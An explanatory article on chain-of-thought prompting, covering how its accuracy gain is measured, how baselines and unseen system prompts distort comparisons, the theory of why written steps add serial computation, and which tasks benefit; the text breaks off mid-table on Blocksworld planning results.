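# Chain-of-Thought Prompting: When It Improves Accuracy, and How Hidden Provider Prompts Distort the Comparison

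## What chain-of-thought prompting is and how its benefit is measured

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting is a way of asking a language model a question so that it writes out intermediate steps before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) introduced the method under that name and defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps" leading to the output. The method more than doubled the scores of the largest models of the time on a test of school arithmetic, without retraining.

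Testers measure whether chain-of-thought prompting helps on a task by running the same questions with and without it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a run without it.

### The text a model reads

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the model predicts tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete, so everything the model has already written is part of the input for what it writes next.

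A prompt is the text a person gives a model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, as other language models do. Software first turns the conversation into one string using a chat template, a fixed format whose special markers show where the user's message begins and where the reply should start. Each model has its own markers, and using the wrong ones makes it perform far worse.

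The template usually also has room for a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that sets how the model should behave. In Hugging Face's example, the system prompt is an instruction to respond in the style of a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the reply begins "Matey". Someone who saw only the question and the reply could not tell where the dialect came from.

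People use commercial models mainly through a chat app, on the web or a phone, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's program send text to the model and receive its reply. The same question can reach the model with different text in front of it through the app than through the API. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, some versions of which the company does not publish, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API.

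### One question, three prompts

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, University of Tokyo and Google, 2022) illustrates the effect with a word problem about a juggler. Of the juggler's 16 balls, half are for golf, and half of those are blue. The model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are.

A direct prompt asks for the answer without any reasoning first. Kojima and colleagues did this by ending the prompt with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which leaves the model little to do except produce a number. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, answered 8, which is the number of golf balls. It needed to halve that number once more to get the correct answer.

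To request a chain of thought, a step-by-step prompt keeps the same question but ends with "Let's think step by step." GPT-3 then wrote that half of the 16 balls are golf balls, which makes 8, and that half of those are blue, which makes 4, the correct answer.

A default prompt contains only the question, with no instruction to reason or to answer immediately. Depending on the model, the response may be just a number or a paragraph of working that ends with the number, because many recent models reason without being asked.

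Kojima and colleagues report no default condition. The closest equivalent is their test of irrelevant openings on the arithmetic test MultiArith, where they wrote "Abrakadabra!" or "It's a beautiful day." after the question and let the model continue. Accuracy was 15.5% and 13.1%, slightly below the 17.7% with the direct prompt. An odd opening is not quite the same as no opening, but a 2022 model apparently did not usefully work through the problem without being prompted to. If so, it made little difference then whether the comparison used a direct prompt or a default one. Nobody can assume that today, because Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list "always-on adaptive thinking" as a feature of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

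### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues used few-shot prompting, in which several solved problems come before the real question and the model continues the pattern. Ordinary few-shot examples give only a question and its answer, but they added the working to each answer. In one example, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The plain version reads "The answer is 11", while the worked version first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after the plain example, but after the worked one it subtracted, added and correctly answered 9.

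Kojima and colleagues dropped the worked examples, which makes their method zero-shot. They used the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", for every task. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this avoids having to write new examples for each kind of task but often raises accuracy by less than worked examples do.

The best-known results are from two tests. One is MultiArith, which comes from Subhro Roy and Dan Roth's *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (2016), where it has a different name. It has 600 problems from a worksheet site, 100 for each of six pairings of operations, such as addition followed by subtraction. The problems contain no irrelevant numbers. In a typical one, Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolates and 5 boxes of caramels, with 4 pieces in each box, and the task is to find the total number of pieces, which is 28.

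GSM8K is harder. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected its 8,500 problems at OpenAI from human writers. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives one of the shorter ones: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? (The answer is 72.)

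With a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, the zero-shot sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on the 600 MultiArith problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. In Kojima and colleagues' runs, accuracy was higher with eight worked examples, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues had earlier compared worked examples with plain ones on GSM8K. Worked examples raised accuracy from 15.6% to 46.9% for GPT-3, and from 17.9% to 56.9% for PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

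Accuracy depended a good deal on the exact wording of the opening. Kojima and colleagues tested 16 openings on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" scored highest. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as the direct prompt.

These scores are now out of date. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by a naive extrapolation from their own training runs, that a model would need 10 quadrillion parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on synthetic problems. Wei and colleagues saw gains from chain-of-thought prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, and the worked examples lowered the GSM8K score of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 4.0% to 2.4%. The necessary size has been falling since, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, partly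 because developers now train models specifically to produce chains of thought. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

### From question to score

Each of these percentages is the end of a procedure, and each stage of the procedure can move the number.

The tester takes a question with a known answer and puts it in a wrapper made up of the instruction to reason or not to reason, any examples, the chat template and perhaps a system prompt. Testing software automates much of this. In the manual for lm-evaluation-harness, a common open-source testing tool, *Chat templates* describes one option that applies the model's template and another that inserts a system prompt chosen by the tester. In a clean comparison, the wrappers for the two conditions differ only in what they say about reasoning. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought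 via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) follows that rule explicitly. Its step-by-step prompt for Google's Gemma 3 models tells the model to break the problem into logical steps and prescribes the form of the last line.

Next the model generates a response. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so its zero-shot results involve no chance. Other settings draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Response length is normally capped too. The cap was 128 tokens for most of the models in this experiment, and some of the sample responses in the paper's appendix break off mid-sentence.

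A program then has to find the answer in the prose. For the step-by-step condition, Kojima and colleagues ran the model a second time on the question, the reasoning it had just written, and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They took the first number that followed as the answer. For multiple-choice questions, they took the first capital letter. This method is crude enough to give credit for a response that names several choices. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model concluded "B, C, and D", which the rule counts as B, the correct choice.

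Finally, the program compares the extracted answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong. The working doesn't affect the mark. Wei and colleagues found a response to a question about 36 sunbathing penguins, a third of which go swimming while another third go inside to eat. The model worked out that each third is 12 and gave 12 as the number still sunbathing. It never did the subtraction, but 12 happens to be the correct answer, so the response was marked right.

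The extraction stage alone can determine whether chain-of-thought appears to help. Kojima and colleagues used two different answer phrases to score StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether a pear would sink in water. When the phrase included "(Yes or No)", the direct prompt got 12.7% and the step-by-step prompt 54.8%, an apparent gain of 42.1 points. When the phrase was "The answer is" (preceded by "Therefore" in the step-by-step condition), the figures were 54.3% and 52.3%, a loss of 2 points. Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, so 12.7% probably means that the program often failed to find a usable yes or no, which makes the score a poor measure of the model's reasoning. More generally, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton business school, reports that small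 changes in prompting and evaluation can produce dramatically different results from the same model.

### The gain depends on the baseline

The CoT gain is the accuracy with the step-by-step prompt minus the accuracy with a stated baseline, in percentage points:

CoT gain = accuracy (step-by-step prompt) − accuracy (baseline)

The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends on the baseline as much as on the prompt. Kojima and colleagues tested enough conditions on text-davinci-002 to show how much the gain varies when the model and questions stay the same.

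| Baseline | Step-by-step condition | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, no examples | "Let's think step by step" | 17.7 → 78.7 (+61.0) | 10.4 → 40.7 (+30.3) |
| Eight examples showing answers only | "Let's think step by step", no examples | 33.8 → 78.7 (+44.9) | 15.6 → 40.7 (+25.1) |
| Eight examples with worked reasoning | The same examples with "Let's think step by step" added | 93.0 → 92.8 (−0.2) | 48.7 → 51.5 (+2.8) |

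The MultiArith gain is 16 points smaller against the second baseline than against the first. Against the third it disappears, because the worked examples in that baseline already get the model to reason without the extra sentence. A tester who didn't know the baseline included those examples would conclude from the −0.2 that writing out steps is useless for arithmetic, even though it raised accuracy by about 60 points on this model and these questions.

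Recent measurements often look like that last row. *Prompting Science Report 2: The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for step-by-step thinking brought modest average improvements in ordinary models, particularly when they did not already work step by step by default. Reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long chain-of-thought before answering, improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer. A CoT gain near zero therefore cannot show whether steps do not help with the task or the baseline already contained them, either through the model's training or through an instruction the tester never saw.

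## How writing out steps can raise accuracy

The main explanation for why writing out steps can raise accuracy is that it lets a language model do more operations in sequence. The model does a fixed number of sequential operations to produce each token, but when it writes out a step, it can start the next round of operations from that result.

### A fixed number of layers per token

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the input layer turns each token into a list of numbers. At every position in the text, each layer above mixes in information from other positions, an operation called attention, and then puts the result through a further calculation. The numbers at the last position of the top layer determine the next token.

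A model can process the positions in a question in parallel, but it has to run its layers in order because each layer needs the output of the one below. If a model has 80 layers, whatever it works out before its first output token has to fit into those 80 stages. A longer question adds more positions to process in parallel, but no more stages.

Each written token is fed back into the bottom of the stack, and the next token gets another 80 layers that can start from it. After 50 written tokens, the longest chain of operations that depend on each other is 51 × 80 = 4,080 layers long. In a standard transformer, the written token is the only route from the top of the stack back to the bottom. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, builds on a related measure by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the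 longest path through a computation that does not pass through something a person could read. If the chain-of-thought counts as readable, that path in a standard transformer is about as long as one pass through the stack.

The steps also work as memory. The model can attend to any earlier token, so once it has written down a number, it doesn't have to work it out again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", meaning a stored result that the next round of computation can use.

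### An example with swaps

Five boxes hold a coin, a key, a ring, a stamp and a button. Someone makes six swaps, and the question is which box the key ends up in.

| Swap | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin | key | ring | stamp | button |
| 1 and 3 | ring | key | coin | stamp | button |
| 3 and 5 | ring | key | button | stamp | coin |
| 2 and 3 | ring | button | key | stamp | coin |
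| 1 and 5 | coin | button | key | stamp | ring |
| 3 and 4 | coin | button | stamp | key | ring |
| 4 and 5 | coin | button | stamp | ring | key |

The key ends up in box 5. Each row of the table depends only on the row above and one swap, so a model that writes out the table takes six easy steps. A model that has to answer at once must get the same result in a single pass through its layers. It also can't ignore the order of the swaps, because reversing the last two would leave the key in box 4.

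A model could use fewer rounds by combining each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, which it can do without knowing where the objects are. Six swaps would become three rearrangements, then two, then one, taking three rounds instead of six. For 1,000 swaps it would take ten rounds. This may be part of how large models can answer short puzzles of this kind directly. But longer puzzles still need more rounds, and a model's number of layers is fixed.

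### What the theorems prove

Theorists have made this argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A transformer that answers without writing out steps, and stores its numbers with limited precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which checks whether most of its inputs are on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, note that working out the result of a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects, as the swap puzzle requires, is widely conjectured to fall outside this class.

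Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how fast the number of written steps grows with the input length, n. The middle column gives the approximate number of steps when n is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Steps allowed | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
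| n | 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the swap puzzle |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | varies | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of possible states and moves from one to another as it reads its input. The five boxes have 120 possible arrangements, so the swap puzzle is a machine with 120 states. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof for this row uses much the same procedure as the table of boxes. The transformer writes the current state as a token, uses attention to find the next input symbol, then looks up the new state and writes it.

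According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, a transformer limited to a logarithmic number of steps remains within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assumed an idealised form of attention, but the survey also lists a 2026 theorem by Jiang and colleagues that a transformer with softmax attention, the kind in wide use, can simulate any computer program if given unlimited steps. In Li and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought dramatically improved accuracy on combining rearrangements and on other tasks that are hard to do in parallel. The improvement was especially large for transformers with few layers, as expected under the serial account.

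The theorems assume that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most specialists believe this, but nobody had proved it when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026. If the two classes were the same, the proof that steps add power would fail.

A bigger gap lies between the theorems and trained models. The positive results show that some setting of a transformer's parameters would carry out the procedure but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that training would find it. The limits do apply to trained models, since training can't find a setting that doesn't exist, but they concern inputs of unbounded length. No theorem rules out a large model doing the eight steps of the longest GSM8K problems in one pass. The theorems explain why written steps must eventually help as problems get longer, but not whether a particular model needs them for a particular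 school problem.

In theory, writing out steps doesn't help with everything either. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, treated a task as a finite list of N questions and answers for a transformer to reproduce. In the worst case, the number of parameters the transformer needs is roughly proportional to N, with or without steps. They suggest that chain-of-thought will probably have no effect on problems with no explicit algorithm. That is plausible, since without a procedure there are no useful intermediate results to write down. However, most of their theorems are about transformers that receive no explicit information about token positions, so it is unclear how far they apply to commercial models.

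Models can also do more sequential computation without writing out steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses "looped" transformers, which instead send their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. In theory, they can do any deterministic computation that chain-of-thought can do in the same number of rounds.

### How errors accumulate

Each written step is also a chance to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, then it gets a chain of n steps right with probability

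p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A model that is right 95% of the time on each row of the swap table would get all six rows right 74% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half after 69 steps. Small improvements in per-step accuracy therefore matter a great deal for long problems. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate on 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

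The formula is a simplification. It can underestimate accuracy, because a model may correct a mistake or reach the right answer in spite of one, as with the sunbathing penguins. It can also overestimate accuracy if steps get harder as the chain gets longer, since a single value of p is then too high for the later ones.

### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves deciding what to calculate and then doing the calculation. The serial account suggests that written steps should help mainly with the calculation. Sprague and colleagues tested this by separating the two tasks.

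One of their examples involves a person called Courtney, who said that there were 48 people, which overstated the number by 20%. The plan for this problem is a short computer program that divides 48 by 1.2. Executing the plan means doing the division, which gives 40. For logic problems, the plan is a set of formulas. The researchers compared five settings, all with worked examples in the prompt:

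| Setting | Formal plan? | How the answer is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | The model answers at once |
| Chain-of-thought | No | The model reasons in ordinary prose |
| Plan + direct solver | Yes | The model answers at once after writing the plan |
| Plan + CoT solver | Yes | The model works through its plan step by step |
| Plan + tool solver | Yes | A separate program runs the plan |

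They ran these on GSM8K, on GSM8K-Hard, a version of it with larger numbers, and on two logic datasets, ContextHub and FOLIO. The external program was a Python interpreter for the math and an automated theorem prover for the logic.

For many of the models and datasets, models that went straight from a plan to the answer got less than half of the accuracy gain over answering directly. To get most of the gain, they also had to write out the execution, either in ordinary chain-of-thought or by tracing the plan. The difference was clearest in mathematics. This is fairly strong evidence that writing out the execution matters, because a plan is itself written reasoning and still gave only a minority of the gain.

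The external solver did better still in most settings, even though the researchers marked its answer wrong, or guessed at random on multiple-choice questions, whenever a plan was too badly formed to run. They conclude that chain-of-thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers". An interpreter runs the fortieth operation as reliably as the first, so its p is effectively 1, and any remaining errors come from the plan. But it needs a problem that can be expressed as a program or a set of formulas, and Sprague and colleagues found little benefit from chain-of-thought on most tasks that can't be expressed that way.

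Their models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can do more of the execution without writing it down, as the measurements at the end of this section show.

### What happens inside a chain: the shift-cipher study

The error formula treats a chain as a series of identical operations. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied what a model does at each step, using a task simple enough to check letter by letter.

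In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and decoding means moving every letter back three places. In one experiment, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had to decode seven-letter words at all 25 possible shifts. The step-by-step prompt asked for one decoded letter per line and then the whole word. GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy with this prompt, but scored zero for most shifts with an ordinary one.

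By the formula, 85% accuracy per letter would produce that score, since 0.85⁷ is 0.32. But GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic. The researchers identified three factors that affected its score with letters.

The first was noise. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, which fits a model that counts in the shorter direction and sometimes makes mistakes. Another was memorization. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which should be the hardest because it is equally far in both directions. People on internet forums often use that shift to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so it is common in the text that models learn from.

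The third influence was the probability of the answer. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70% right when the answer was a common word such as "mariner" or "paywall", and 26% when it was a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw". Each row of the next table gives outcomes per 100 words, grouped by whether all the written letters were right and whether the final word was right.

| Shift | Decoded word | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Both wrong |
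|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13 | Common | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote every letter correctly in its steps for 16 of 100 common words and 16 of 100 nonsense words. The whole difference in final accuracy between the two groups arose when it combined the letters into an answer. If it had written S, T, A, Z, it might well answer STAY. This tendency to produce real words led to many right answers from faulty chains when the correct answer was a real word, but also to wrong answers from correct chains when it wasn't. Of the 70 common words that GPT-4 got right, 55 followed a chain with at least one wrong letter. The written steps therefore contributed to the answer without fully determining it, and a model's final accuracy can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its steps.

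Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. The results cover only one task and models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems.

### Does the content of the steps matter?

GPT-4 needed the decoded letters themselves in its input, and the extra computation from writing more tokens was not enough. Prabhakar and colleagues told it to go through the same lines but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In one version, they also told it to think of the correct letter without writing it. Accuracy fell back to about the level of the ordinary prompt.

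The serial account predicts this, because a row of asterisks doesn't feed intermediate results back into the model's first layer. Such filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent operations. Prabhakar and colleagues cite two earlier studies consistent with this account. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from filler, while Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that models could use it after being trained specifically to do so.

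Newer models seem to benefit from filler without special training. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave models maths problems followed by a count from 1 up to some number, and told them that the count was extra space to process the problem. Recent models did better with the count than without it. The extra positions may have allowed more parallel work, such as calculating several parts of the problem at once. The wording may also have helped by suggesting that the problem called for careful work, since models are sensitive to such details. A researcher could check this by keeping the count but describing it as a distraction.

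### What models can solve without writing

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) extends Greenblatt's work to 43 benchmarks from different fields. It measures the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. Without chain-of-thought, GPT-5.5 and similar models had a horizon of roughly three minutes. People can do a good deal of school arithmetic in that time. For example, Kojima and colleagues' juggler problem, which GPT-3 got wrong without writing out steps in 2022, takes most people a few seconds.

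The horizon without written reasoning has doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the field, which is slower than the horizon with it. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with chain-of-thought, about twice as fast as Redwood Research's overall figure. Over two years, doubling every six months multiplies the horizon by 16, while doubling every year multiplies it by 4. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since then to reasoning that models write out. Some of the benchmark questions test recall of facts, so the three-minute figure does not measure reasoning alone.

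Greenblatt found that models did much worse than their average on multi-hop questions, in which the answer to one lookup is needed to start the next. To answer "In what year was the architect of this building born?", for example, the model has to retrieve the architect before it can retrieve the year. Writing the architect's name first turns one difficult question into two easy ones and takes only a few tokens.

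The more accurate a model's direct answers are, the less writing out steps can improve them. Under the error formula, a chain of n steps beats a direct answer only if pⁿ is higher than the direct answer's accuracy. If a model gets 20% of eight-step problems right without written steps, writing them out helps as long as it gets each step right more than 82% of the time. If it already gets 90% right, it needs more than 98.7% accuracy per step to improve, and even a flawless chain would add only 10 percentage points.

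## Which tasks gain from step-by-step prompting and which do not

If written steps help mainly by letting a model carry out a long calculation, they should raise accuracy a lot in arithmetic and formal logic, and do little for questions that involve no calculation. Sprague and colleagues checked this by collecting other researchers' published results and running their own tests. Both sets of results broadly fit the prediction, with some exceptions.

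### Results from 110 papers

For the survey, the researchers started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, and kept the 516 that mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice. Of these, 110 compared a step-by-step prompt with a direct prompt on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts of either kind, the researchers used the best score for each kind. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by description, without considering the scores.

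The average CoT gain was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks, such as putting words in order or tracking coin flips, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. Average accuracy across these three categories rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. In the other 11 categories, which include commonsense questions, reading comprehension and translation, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Even that small rise may overstate the benefit, because people who publish a reasoning method tend to test it where they expect it to work.

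Some tasks outside the three categories also showed large gains, but several of them involved a calculation. In one, the model follows walking directions and must count its steps. In another, called Moral Scenarios, it judges two separate stories and picks the option that matches both verdicts. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the scores. They also found a few gains that don't fit them, such as on a task where the model states how confident it is in its answer.

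### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. They checked that the direct prompt suppressed reasoning by measuring how far into each response the answer began. With the direct prompt, the answer began within the first 60 characters on average for all but one of the model-dataset pairs they list. With the step-by-step prompt, it usually began after several hundred. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, so this is an unusually clean baseline.

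The table shows accuracy on some of the datasets, averaged from the individual scores of 14 models (13 for the murder mysteries).

| Dataset | Task | Direct prompt (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 32.1 | 84.4 | +52.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.7 | 49.3 | +27.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Puzzles, many of them algorithmic | 50.3 | 65.6 | +15.3 |
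| MuSR murder mysteries | Naming the culprit in a story | 61.9 | 72.3 | +10.4 |
| MuSR object placements | Saying where a character would look for something | 49.1 | 57.6 | +8.5 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge | 68.7 | 73.0 | +4.3 |
| LSAT logic games | Ordering and grouping puzzles | 25.9 | 28.0 | +2.1 |
| LSAT reading | Questions about a passage | 73.5 | 73.2 | −0.3 |
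| LSAT logical reasoning | Questions about a short argument | 65.9 | 65.2 | −0.7 |
| MuSiQue | Questions that combine several facts | 63.5 | 62.4 | −1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 79.2 | 77.9 | −1.3 |
| MuSR team allocation | Dividing people between jobs | 56.0 | 53.3 | −2.7 |

The LSAT results are perhaps the most surprising. The logical reasoning questions on this American law school admission test ask, for example, which fact would weaken an argument. Most people would call that reasoning, but the models did no better on average when they wrote their reasoning out. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points, while Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, lost 7.8. The results on the logic games are less informative because, with either prompt, the models scored only a little above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

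MuSiQue consists of multi-hop questions, so the lack of a gain seems to conflict with Greenblatt's finding that models are especially weak at these when they can't write anything down. One likely reason for the difference is that MuSiQue comes with passages that contain the facts, whereas a model that has to recall each fact from memory gets more help from writing down the first. Sprague and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain on tasks like these to each step being easy, even when there are several.

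StrategyQA and MuSR are the main exceptions among the tasks without explicit mathematics or logic. Both use questions designed to need several steps. The researchers ran significance tests on 14 models across 13 datasets of commonsense, knowledge and informal reasoning, with a strict threshold to account for the 182 comparisons. Step-by-step prompting was significantly better in 59. Of these, 26 were on MMLU, a broad exam, and its harder version, MMLU Pro, both of which include much mathematics. StrategyQA improved significantly for 10 models and MuSR for 6. A threshold this strict will miss some small real gains, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the effect is zero.

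Some of the small gains may come from how the responses were scored. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o mini rose from 82.6% to 93.3%. But the scoring program couldn't find an answer in 10.0% of the model's direct responses, while it found one in every step-by-step response. If the responses without a readable answer counted as wrong, formatting could account for nearly the whole gain. Qwen 2 7B shows the same pattern on this test, with a gain of 8.6 points and no readable answer in 10.7% of direct responses.

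The choice of step-by-step prompt mattered little by comparison. Four common versions gave similar average results with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets. In 2022, however, Kojima and colleagues found differences of tens of points between opening phrases.

### The equals sign

MMLU covers dozens of subjects, from elementary mathematics to medical genetics, so an average gain on it could come from any of them. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and responses to predict when written steps would help. They found that the presence of an equals sign predicted this just as well as the classifier did.

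They then divided the questions by whether "=" appeared in the question or in the model's step-by-step response, and calculated how much of each model's total gain came from each group.

| Model | Questions with "=" | Total gain (points) | From questions with "=" | From the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.6% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.3% | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
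| Llama 2 7B | 10.9% | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Across the 14 models, the median share of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting that came from questions with an equals sign was about 62%. The share was 10% for Llama 2 7B, 58% for GPT-4o and about 95% for Llama 3.1 70B. The often-quoted figure of "as much as 95%" is therefore close to the top of the range.

Step-by-step prompting still has a large effect on questions with an equals sign. These questions make up only about a tenth of the exam but added 2.4 points to GPT-4o's overall score, so its accuracy on them rose by roughly 23 points. Its accuracy on the other questions rose by 2 points. On MMLU Pro, where over 40% of questions involve an equals sign, such questions supplied 17.1 of the 17.7 points GPT-4o gained.

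This method can't be used to predict which questions will benefit, because the equals sign may appear only in the model's response. Subject labels are a rough guide at best. Business, for example, was among the subjects that gained most on MMLU Pro, because many of its questions involve calculating amounts of money.

### What counts as symbolic

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic, and so is a puzzle that translates readily into formal logic. Their non-symbolic examples include a CommonsenseQA question about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day (at a waterfall). Someone could express that question in logic or simulate the physics, but there is no standard way to do it.

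"To CoT or not to CoT?" treats the distinction between symbolic and non-symbolic reasoning as a spectrum, with the MuSR stories somewhere in the middle. Each murder mystery follows a formal rule that the murderer is the person with a motive, the means and an opportunity. But deciding whether a character had a motive takes ordinary judgement about people.

The team allocation stories test this distinction well. A model reads about several people and has to find the best way to divide them between jobs. It has to judge from the story how good each person is at each job and how well they get on, which is informal, and compare the possible teams, which is closer to arithmetic. If a formal part were enough, written steps should help here about as much as in the murder mysteries.

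Sprague and colleagues tested nine models both with and without a solved example in the prompt. Without one, step-by-step prompting lowered average accuracy from 55.3% to 50.3%. When the prompt included one solved story, showing the worked reasoning instead of only the answer raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 62.4%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 54.4% to 90.0%. The researchers think the final step was hard to follow from the instructions alone and clearer in the example.

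So the task did contain a procedure that written steps could carry out, but most of the models had to be shown it. The symbolic label therefore indicates where a gain is possible, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular prompt will produce one. The label also doesn't fit the result for MuSiQue well, since the researchers class it as partly symbolic and it gained nothing. The amount of work in carrying out the steps, which the last section called execution, seems to predict the gain better than the label does.

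### Planning problems that outgrow the examples

Planning problems are symbolic, and a model that follows a correct method can solve them at any size. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether worked examples teach a model such a method. They used Blocksworld, a planning problem about rearranging blocks one at a time. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20 blocks.

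| Prompt | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| No examples, "let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Worked examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
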